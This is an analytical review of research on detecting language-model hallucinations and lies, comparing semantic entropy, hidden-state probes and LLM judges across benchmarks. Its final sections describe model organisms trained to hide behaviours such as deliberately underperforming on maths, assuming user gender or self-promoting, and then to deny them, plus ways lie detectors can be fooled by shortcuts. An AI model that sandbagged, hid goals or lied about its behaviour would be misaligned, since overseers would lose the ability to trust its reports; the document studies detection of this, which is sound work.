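Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, estimate a question's ambiguity without generating answers. A language model lists possible clarifications of the question, the method groups those with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", two clarifications about the American series and two about the British one would give a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a model had learned only the American date and gave it for all four clarifications, a measure based on answers would be 0 and miss the ambiguity.

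Across three benchmarks, their approach detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, a small improvement on the weak 0.609 for methods that compare answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The method does not predict errors, and it does not cover questions with several valid answers. "Name a Nobel laureate in physics" has a single interpretation, so it would score 0 whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

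Sampled answers can contain information that entropy discards. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, gave ten sampled answers to a second model and asked it why they disagreed. On the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The explanations in the answers show that the question is unclear, but the entropy would be the same if the model were guessing between the two names.

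### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues did not intend semantic entropy to catch consistent misconceptions, but models also show them on ordinary test sets. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on SQuAD. These errors have an entropy of 0, so they can at best tie with a correct answer. Even if semantic entropy ranked everything else perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.88 + 0.12/2 = 0.94.

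In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of detector on such errors. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. For each of four models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA, they built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. The two had equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC.

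| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails on the first group because of how the group is defined. If every error scores 0, the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also score 0, so it can't exceed 0.5. The few scores slightly above 0.5 presumably arose because the detector's own ten samples sometimes differed. The table is therefore little help in judging semantic entropy in general, but it does show that the other detectors also perform worse on these errors.

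A detector that uses hidden states can still miss an error that the model repeats. EigenScore, for example, gives its lowest score to ten identical answers, even if they are all wrong. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a different method that uses the model's internals and needs no error labels. They add random noise to the vectors that represent the question and measure how much the gradient changes. The gradient gives the change in the model's weights that would make its answer more or less likely. They expect it to change more for a memorised error than for a fact learned from many contexts. They report that this method outperforms detectors based on entropy and on hidden states.

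### Whether probes need examples of these errors

The probes in Tan and colleagues' study, even the one trained on the other question set, had learned from labelled examples of self-consistent errors, which a deployed probe might lack. Tan and colleagues did not train a probe on inconsistent errors and test it on self-consistent ones, so their study does not show whether a probe can detect repeated errors without such examples.

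Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, provide some evidence that such examples help a little. They first checked that a model could consistently answer a question, then changed the prompt so that it gave a wrong answer. High-certainty errors of this kind occurred at rates of 9 to 43 percent. Probes trained specifically on these errors were 1 to 5 percent better at reducing them than general-purpose methods.

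*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors look like correct answers inside the model. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together, and it would use the same association to say correctly that he studied there. To find these errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person or thing in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated.

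For Llama-3-8B, detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest. Selecting associated errors puts probes at a disadvantage because the model's internal processing of these errors resembles that of correct answers. Tan and colleagues' selection similarly disadvantages semantic entropy. The study classified errors without drawing samples, so associated errors are not necessarily ones the model repeats.

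Associated errors made up about 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent of answers about the most popular. A benchmark about obscure people would therefore make probes look better than a benchmark about celebrities would.

Tan and colleagues also fed a model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors, while a probe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.813 and one on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874. Much of what the original probe detects may therefore be information that any model can compute from the text, such as how plausible the answer is, rather than a signal of the mistake found only in the first model's hidden states.

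### How the mixture decides the winner

AUROC averages over the errors in a test set, so we can use these results to estimate how a detector would score on a different mix of errors. If a share r of the errors is self-consistent and the correct answers stay the same, a detector's AUROC is r times its score on the self-consistent errors plus (1 − r) times its score on the others. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.522 on the self-consistent errors and 0.923 on the others, and the probe trained on SciQ scored 0.740 and 0.899.

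| Self-consistent share of errors | Semantic entropy | Probe trained on SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.923 | 0.899 |
| 10 percent | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 30 percent | 0.802 | 0.851 |

Semantic entropy outperforms the probe only when the share is below about 10 percent. On the same questions, the break-even point is about 6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 percent for Mistral-12B, while for Qwen2.5-14B the probe does better at any share. On SciQ, the probe trained on TriviaQA does better at any share for all four models. These figures probably overstate the probes' performance, since each probe was trained on only one type of error.

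Questions with several valid answers also lower semantic entropy's AUROC. If a tenth of the correct answers came from questions like the Nobel laureate one and had higher entropy than every error, the AUROC would fall from 0.923 to 0.9 × 0.923 = 0.83. A probe that reads one answer doesn't have to treat variation among answers as a sign of error, but none of these studies tested such a probe on matched single-answer and multi-answer questions.

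Sampling detectors therefore do best on single-answer questions where the model's errors vary, while probes do relatively better when the model repeats its errors and the probe's training data includes similar ones. The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the model. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. On the same questions, semantic entropy can therefore work better for a small model and a probe for a large one.

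## Probes trained on the benchmark's own labels

When the tested model writes its own answers, a probe and semantic entropy can both predict whether an answer is wrong. The probe still has an advantage, because it usually trains on labelled answers from the same dataset. This advantage can decide which method wins. In *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which covered four datasets and two models, the probe beat semantic entropy in all eight tests when it had trained on the dataset used for testing, but in only 8 of 24 when it had trained on a different dataset.

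### How a probe can score well by learning the topic

Researchers normally split a dataset at random into training and test questions. No question appears in both sets, but the sets have the same topics, question types and error rates. A probe can therefore learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, which also helps it on the test questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about capital cities, of which the model answers 90 correctly, and 100 about minor battles, of which it answers 30 correctly. A probe that has learned only to recognise the topic scores every answer about a capital 0.1 and every answer about a battle 0.7. The 80 wrong and 120 correct answers form 9,600 pairs, each with one wrong and one correct answer.

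| Topic of wrong answer | Topic of correct answer | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Capital | 70 × 90 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Battle | Battle | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Capital | Capital | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Capital | Battle | 10 × 30 = 300 | 0 |

The probe's AUROC is 7,800 / 9,600 = 0.81, although it is no better than chance within either topic. It would score higher than a detector that ranks wrong answers above correct ones 75 percent of the time in every row of the table. On a new dataset with only questions about battles, the probe's AUROC would be 0.5.

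Unlike a paired-label protocol, a generate-then-judge protocol lets any detector benefit from recognising hard questions. Semantic entropy benefits when a model's answers vary more on hard questions. But it is calculated separately for each question and uses no labels, so it cannot learn, for example, that the model usually answers questions about battles incorrectly.

### What correctness labels add

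In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy did better on average than probes trained on the same dataset. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For each question, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, which an LLM judge marked, and ten more at temperature 1 for computing semantic entropy.

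Their correctness probe is a logistic regression trained on 700 labelled questions to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. They also tested a semantic entropy probe, which Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) as an alternative to sampling that takes less compute. This probe is also linear, but it is trained to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. Training it requires sampled answers to the training questions but no correctness labels. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models.

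| Detector | Uses correctness labels | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Correctness probe | yes | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy probe | no | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Token log-probability | no | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |

The two probes use the same kind of classifier and the same training questions, so the difference in their AUROC is a fair estimate of what correctness labels add. The labels raised AUROC by 0.056 on TriviaQA and 0.049 on MedicalQA, but made almost no difference on BioASQ.

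Semantic entropy beat the correctness probe in 8 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, lost in 3 and tied in 1. On TriviaQA, it was 0.07 ahead for Llama but 0.04 behind for Qwen. Each test set has only about 150 questions and most scores have a standard error of about 0.04, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Both probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so their predictions are based on the question and not the answer. A probe that reads the answer might have done better, but the study did not test one.

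### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

Phillips and colleagues argue for using both signals. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the correctness probe was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each may contain information that the other lacks. Repeated errors are another reason to combine them. Many of Qwen's answers, including some wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of 0, but the probe's scores for these answers varied and were often higher for the wrong ones.

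They combined the two scores with a second logistic regression. They describe the improvements in AUROC as consistent, but adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of the 12 combinations, all with Qwen or Gemma, and lowered it in the other 7. The average rose by about 0.01 on TriviaQA and fell by 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two datasets.

Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe, which may explain the losses. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the combination would rely on it too heavily. For Ministral on MedicalQA, the combination scored 0.628, much closer to the probe alone (0.569) than to semantic entropy alone (0.772). Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

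### The same cached answers for every detector

Li and colleagues designed *OpenHalDet* so that all its detectors judge the same answers. For each question, the benchmark stores one main answer, five sampled answers, token probabilities and hidden states. Each detector computes its score from whichever of these its level of access allows. The benchmark has 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code and tool use, and full results for four models. Detectors that need training use 60 percent of each dataset, and 20 percent is for testing.

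Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model raises the performance ceiling but does not guarantee robust gains. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. The white-box detectors ranged from 0.567 to 0.755 and included both the best and the worst detector for that model.

The table shows which detectors use hidden states, which learn from the benchmark's labels, and the range of their overall AUROC across the four models. MIND and PRISM are small neural networks that take hidden states as input, and PRISM uses a specially worded prompt to produce its hidden states.

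| Detector | Hidden states | Trained on the benchmark's labels | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | yes | 0.733–0.784 |
| MIND | yes | yes | 0.742–0.757 |
| PRISM | yes | yes | 0.689–0.783 |
| ICR Probe | yes | yes | 0.587–0.611 |
| EigenScore | yes | no | 0.609–0.651 |
| Contrast-consistent search | yes | only to set the direction of the score | 0.567–0.604 |
| Self-assessment | no | no | 0.672–0.718 |
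| Perplexity | no | no | 0.648–0.732 |
| Semantic entropy | no | no | 0.584–0.621 |

The best detector for each model was either SAPLMA or MIND, and both train on the benchmark's labels. EigenScore and contrast-consistent search also use hidden states but don't train on the labels, and they scored below perplexity for all four models. The higher top scores among hidden-state detectors may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the hidden states. The ICR Probe uses both and still scored low. Separating the two effects would require a detector that trains on the same labels but uses only the text, and *OpenHalDet* doesn't include one.

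The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how two detectors were trained. One table lists MIND as unsupervised and the semantic entropy probe as trained on entropy, but the implementation notes describe training both on the hallucination labels. If the notes are right, the semantic entropy probe is a correctness probe, and its results provide little evidence about Kossen and colleagues' method.

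Semantic entropy scored much lower in *OpenHalDet* than in the study by Phillips and colleagues, even with the same model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, their study measured 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.813 for the correctness probe. *OpenHalDet* measured 0.791 for semantic entropy and 0.827 for SAPLMA, which reverses the ranking. One likely reason is that SAPLMA's input includes the answer, while the correctness probe's does not.

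*OpenHalDet* also computes semantic entropy differently. It uses half as many samples and weights each one by its likelihood, whereas Phillips and colleagues count the samples in each group. If the likelihoods are for whole answers, as the description suggests, one long answer can receive almost all the weight. For example, an answer with a log-likelihood of −40 would get about 22,000 times the weight of one with a log-likelihood of −50. With only those two answers, the entropy would be close to 0 even if they disagreed.

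This may be why semantic entropy scored only 0.503 to 0.547 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that models answer with written reasoning. A simple comparison of the wording of the same samples scored 0.664 to 0.723. Semantic entropy's low scores in *OpenHalDet* are therefore weak evidence against sampling detectors in general.

### Hallucinated entities in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single label for the whole answer isn't very informative. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead labels individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. After the tested model writes its answer, Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web for each entity and labels it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels count as hallucinations.

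Their linear probe scores every token, and each entity gets the highest score among its tokens. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The researchers trained both on about 25,000 labelled answers written by five models, about 22,000 of them long. To adapt semantic entropy to long answers, they gave the model the text before an entity, sampled ten continuations, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy.

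The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact and HealthBench (medical conversations) have long answers, and MATH consists of maths problems. The probes were not trained on any examples from HealthBench or MATH.

| Test set | Model size | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
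| HealthBench | 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes have a large lead on long answers, probably in part because of how semantic entropy was adapted. Just as some questions have several valid answers, the text before an entity often allows many true continuations. After "She also received", for example, a model could name any of several prizes the person won. Farquhar and colleagues' version for biographies, which asks specific questions about each claim, leaves less room for such variation and might have performed better.

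The labels may also favour the probes, because the same automated process labelled both the training data and the long test answers. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84 percent of 50 entities. In another check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The process caught 80.6 percent of them but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. True but obscure details are especially likely to be mislabelled, because an entity counts as a hallucination when the search finds too little evidence. A probe could therefore raise its score by learning to flag obscure details.

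On MATH, an LLM judge labelled whole solutions by their final answers, so a probe could not benefit from this bias. The linear probe was slightly behind semantic entropy for the 8B model and 0.07 ahead for the 70B model. This suggests that the probe learned something about correctness beyond patterns in the labelling process, but also that its lead on long answers overstates its general advantage.

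For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. Each remaining question therefore has a fixed label, which a probe could in principle predict without seeing the answer. The filter should also help semantic entropy, because a model that is right every time gives consistent answers. Even so, the linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.14 for the 70B model, but only by 0.01 for the 8B model. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models than in smaller ones.

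### Transfer to other datasets

The HealthBench results are good evidence that a probe can work on new prompts, but weaker evidence that it can work on new subjects, because the training data included other medical questions. Answer length made a clearer difference. On Llama-3.1-8B's long answers, linear probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. When tested on the short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

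Many studies train and test a probe only within one dataset. Zhang and colleagues used this design for their main results, following Orgad, Toker and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a widely cited study of the information hidden states contain about errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested each trained probe on the other datasets.

Zhang and colleagues' probe measures how each layer changes the hidden states. A layer updates a token's hidden state using attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. The ICR score compares the tokens that receive the most attention with the tokens whose hidden states the update most resembles. A large mismatch suggests that the update came mostly from stored knowledge. The method averages each layer's scores over all tokens, and a small neural network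 uses these averages to make a prediction. Zhang and colleagues expected the pattern of scores across layers to depend less on the dataset than raw hidden states do.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B. Rows show the training dataset and columns the test dataset.

| Trained on | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.629 |
| SQuAD | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.729 | 0.566 |
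| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.733 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.721 |

The probe averaged 0.764 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.685 when trained on a different one, while semantic entropy averaged 0.733. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe averaged 0.777 and 0.714 in those two conditions, and semantic entropy averaged 0.736. For both models, the probe scored higher than semantic entropy only when its training labels came from the dataset it was tested on.

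Even these averages overstate how well the probe transfers. Its best results came from transfer between HaluEval and HotpotQA, but HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA. Without those two directions, the transfer average falls to 0.669 for Llama and 0.703 for Qwen.

Probes trained without correctness labels can also do worse on a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that changing datasets on a third model, Gemma-2, lowered AUROC by an average of 8.6 percent for their probe, 10.2 percent for SAPLMA and 11.7 percent for the semantic entropy probe. The semantic entropy probe learns from entropy instead of correctness labels, but its training questions still come from one dataset, so it can pick up their topics.

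The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the same method did far worse in *OpenHalDet*. But other work supports the general pattern. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, reported near-chance transfer results for their own probe.

### When training on labels is a fair advantage

Training on a benchmark's labels is a fair advantage if the detector's users will have similar labels. For example, a hospital could ask clinicians to label several hundred of its chatbot's answers and train a probe on them. Results from a single dataset would then be a reasonable guide to the probe's performance, as long as patients kept asking similar questions and the hospital kept the same model.

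Under those conditions, even a probe that recognises only the topic can be useful. In the example with capitals and battles, withholding every answer about a battle would remove 70 of the 80 errors, but also 30 of the 120 correct answers. The probe would not help a user who needs to know which answers about battles to trust.

An auditor looking for errors in an unfamiliar area has no such labels, so the relevant comparison is between semantic entropy and a probe trained on other data. Labelled answers from another model may still be useful if the task is similar. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

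## Lie detection when the label depends on what the model believes

Labelling a lie requires evidence of what the model believes, and how researchers gather it affects which detectors do well. Two studies from 2026 tested probes on some of the same models, all trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. Cooney and colleagues measured median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65 for two probes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995 for theirs in *Telling FIBS*. These figures come from different metrics and tests. The closest comparison in *Telling FIBS* is an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.94.

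### How researchers establish a belief

The usual way to label a lie is to ask the model a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as its belief, and then find a setting in which it says the opposite. Smith and colleagues object that the second setting may have changed the belief. They used a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. But when told to stop roleplaying, Gemini almost always dropped the characters in MASK's prompts, such as an agent hiding a security breach from the President.

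Gemini may just have been following its system prompt. But the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect, so Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" false but not a lie.

Asking a model more questions doesn't always reveal what it believes. Consistent answers to differently worded questions are normally good evidence of a belief, but a model that keeps up a lie also answers consistently. Actions can reveal an animal's beliefs because its wants are fairly predictable. For example, a dog that creeps towards unattended food probably believes nobody is watching. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and a chat model's only actions are more statements.

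Labeling lies by what the model believes makes lie detection benchmarks circular, as both Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues point out. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a benchmark can include only lies that some method has exposed. Those lies may also be easier for other methods to detect, in which case every detector would perform better on the benchmark than on lies nobody has caught.

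The problem is less serious if auditors only want help finding harmful behaviour, because they can test a detector against the behaviour itself, whatever the model believes. The problem matters most for claims about belief, such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal".

### A looser definition in Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, whereas they require the model to hold it in the context where it makes the statement. Under the looser definition, Gemini lies when it calls itself Qwen, because it calls itself Gemini elsewhere. A detector that finds no sign of lying here would be wrong under the looser definition but might be right under the stricter one.

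The trained lies come from versions of four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some versions assume the user is a particular gender but deny doing so when asked. Others give worse answers to reading questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. In one of the prompted settings, the model gets a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, framed so that a correct answer would help cause harm. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under several harmless phrasings.

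Probes and follow-up-question classifiers both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings of *Liars' Bench*, but some of the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's responses in the harmful-knowledge setting. The checking model disagreed with the key for 34 percent of the responses labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If all of those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.77. This is a rough estimate because the checking model also makes mistakes.

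Smith and colleagues found a different problem in an earlier version of this setting. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt the harmful plan. These responses are poor examples of deception because the model immediately revealed the deception.

### Prompted lies and the missing system prompt

Cooney and colleagues built their own prompted test, Varied Deception, from trivia questions. They kept a question only if the tested model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question then appears once under one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once under one of 64 that encourage lying, for example through pressure, roleplay or a direct order. The test has about 5,000 samples. They ran four detectors on it:

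- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and any reasoning the tested model wrote. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The Apollo probe, based on work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, averages its score over the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe (DYL), which is new in this study, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the hidden state at the "yes" or "no".
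- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's replies to 50 yes-or-no follow-up questions.

All four detection methods did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for those models and one more that has no capability score. It lists separately the four models that do not write reasoning before they answer: Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Gemma 3.

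| Detector | Four models without written reasoning | The other 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.52–0.60 | 0.74–0.99 |
| Apollo probe | 0.74–0.84 | 0.64–0.95 |
| DYL probe | 0.70–0.78 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.77–0.84 | 0.74–0.94 |

The judge scores low on the first group because Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from its input, so that it could not read an order to lie. This matters little with a reasoning model, because the reasoning often shows that the model knows the right answer. Without reasoning, the judge gets only a trivia question, a wrong answer, and an instruction not to count honest mistakes as lies. The models without reasoning are also among the least capable in the study, so the judge probably does better on more capable models partly because more of them write down their reasoning.

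The probes do not have this limitation, because a model's attention carries information from the system prompt to later tokens, and the hidden states of an answer can therefore reflect an instruction to lie. In the test, every lie comes with a prompt that encourages lying and every honest answer comes with one that encourages honesty. A probe could score well by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, even if it detected nothing about the answer.

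The Apollo probe's training data encourages this shortcut. It pairs prompts for honesty or deception with factual statements that are missing their last five words. Those words often determine whether a statement is true, so the main difference between the two classes is the prompt.

A detector could also use a shortcut that doesn't involve the prompt and simply recognise false statements. The model can answer all the questions, so nearly all the honest answers should be correct and the lies wrong. Such a detector would score well without any information about belief. Cooney and colleagues use the test mainly to compare detectors, and rely on trained models for stronger evidence about lying.

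### Thirteen models that reason about what they hide

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a behaviour so they can test detectors on it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Two kinds assume the user is male or female, and one underperforms on maths questions asked in English. Others invent citations, promote themselves, steer users away from harming animals or flatter researchers from Anthropic. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

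For each organism, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to think about it explicitly but deny it in its answers. They collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to them. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the responses, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

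To test detectors, they asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it does not have. For example, they might ask a gender organism whether it knows the user's gender, which produces a lie, or the user's age, which produces an honest denial. They then removed every response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

They also tested whether the beliefs affected behaviour outside the training data. One question, for example, asked for a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On such questions, the gender organisms used the trained gender in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49 percent for a similar organism from *Liars' Bench*. On 94 percent of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

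Such checks matter because a model may not know about its own behaviour, in which case its denial is not a lie. Many earlier model organisms use Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Before it was trained as a model organism, it admitted to four of these hidden behaviours on 7 or 8 of 40 questions each, while the two Qwen models admitted to them on at most one.

The table gives balanced accuracy in three conditions. In the second, the base model Qwen 3.5 27B received the gender system prompt instead of the training.

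| Detector | Trivia lies, the two base models | Gender secret in the prompt | Trained organisms, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |
| DYL probe | 0.88–0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.84–0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76–0.80 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The size of the drop is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues compare the organisms with medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on trivia lies, but those medians do not match the paper's own results for the two base models. Some of the probes' losses also come from the alarm threshold, since both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms.

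The second condition helps separate detecting a lie from detecting an order to lie. The same system prompt precedes both the lies about gender and the honest answers to other questions, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting a deceptive prompt. The Apollo probe fell to chance, and even its AUROC was only 0.68. This result would be expected if the probe mostly detected the prompt. The probe may also fail on this type of lie, which is how Cooney and colleagues interpret the result.

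The DYL probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in this condition, so it must respond to more than the presence of a deceptive prompt. It may still detect that the question matches the prompt's instruction to deny something. Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained organisms to the fine-tuning.

### Why the filter favours the judge

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their filter partly explains the judge's lead. Both the filter and the judge look for the hidden belief in the model's reasoning, so the filter removes the lies the judge would be most likely to miss.

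Suppose a model organism tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals its actual belief in 60 of those cases. The judge catches 54 of those 60 lies and none of the other 40. A probe catches 60 percent of each group. Both detectors wrongly flag 10 percent of honest answers.

| Lies in the test | Judge's balanced accuracy | Probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | (0.54 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.72 | (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 |
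| Only the 60 that pass the filter | (0.90 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.90 | (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 |

The filter reverses the ranking even though neither detector has changed. The training taught the organisms to write about their secrets, which adds to the judge's advantage. The judge's 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect lies that models don't mention in their reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that researchers using labels based on reasoning cannot tell whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words.

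### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a format in which reading the answer doesn't help identify the lie. Two organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so only that one is lying. The researchers remove the reasoning from both transcripts.

If the remaining text is identical, a detector that reads only the text gives both items the same score. Its AUROC is then 0.5, for the same reason that a question-only score gets 0.5 on paired answers. The proof does not cover sampling detectors, which can query each model, but they would probably do badly too, because an organism that always denies its goal produces samples that agree whether or not the denial is true.

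The format follows from a distinction between two kinds of knowing falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts evidence in the transcript. For example, the model might tell the user that a program passed its tests after a tool reported that the program failed them. Hollinsworth and colleagues call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because labelling them requires information about the model. That information can be the model's answer when nothing pressures it to lie, or a belief its training must have given it.

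They trained their probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts whose labels come from evidence in the transcript or from well-known facts. These labels do not depend on which model reads the transcript, so the same data can train probes for many models. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. On the matched denials, it had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 percent of the lies while flagging 3 percent of the honest denials.

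A falsehood can count as introspective even if an outsider could detect it from the text. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and an outside model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled them from the questions and answers alone. A detector with the same knowledge as Haiku would do well without access to hidden states. The matched denials are a stronger test because a detector cannot use knowledge of the world to tell which model organism has the goal.

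### Whether the probe could be recognising the model

In the matched test, one organism tells all the lies and the other gives all the honest denials, so a detector that recognised the organism would have a perfect AUROC without detecting lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the transcripts as structurally identical, but the wording could still differ slightly in ways that also identify the organism.

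The probes did not learn this shortcut from labels, because FIBS contains no information about which organism has which goal. But in the main tests each organism has its own probe, and the probes' scores are on different scales. One lie by the maths organism scored −13.1, and one by the citation organism scored 10.3. If the matched test pools scores from two probes, the difference in scale could separate the organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not say whether the test pools scores this way, or which organism gave the honest denials.

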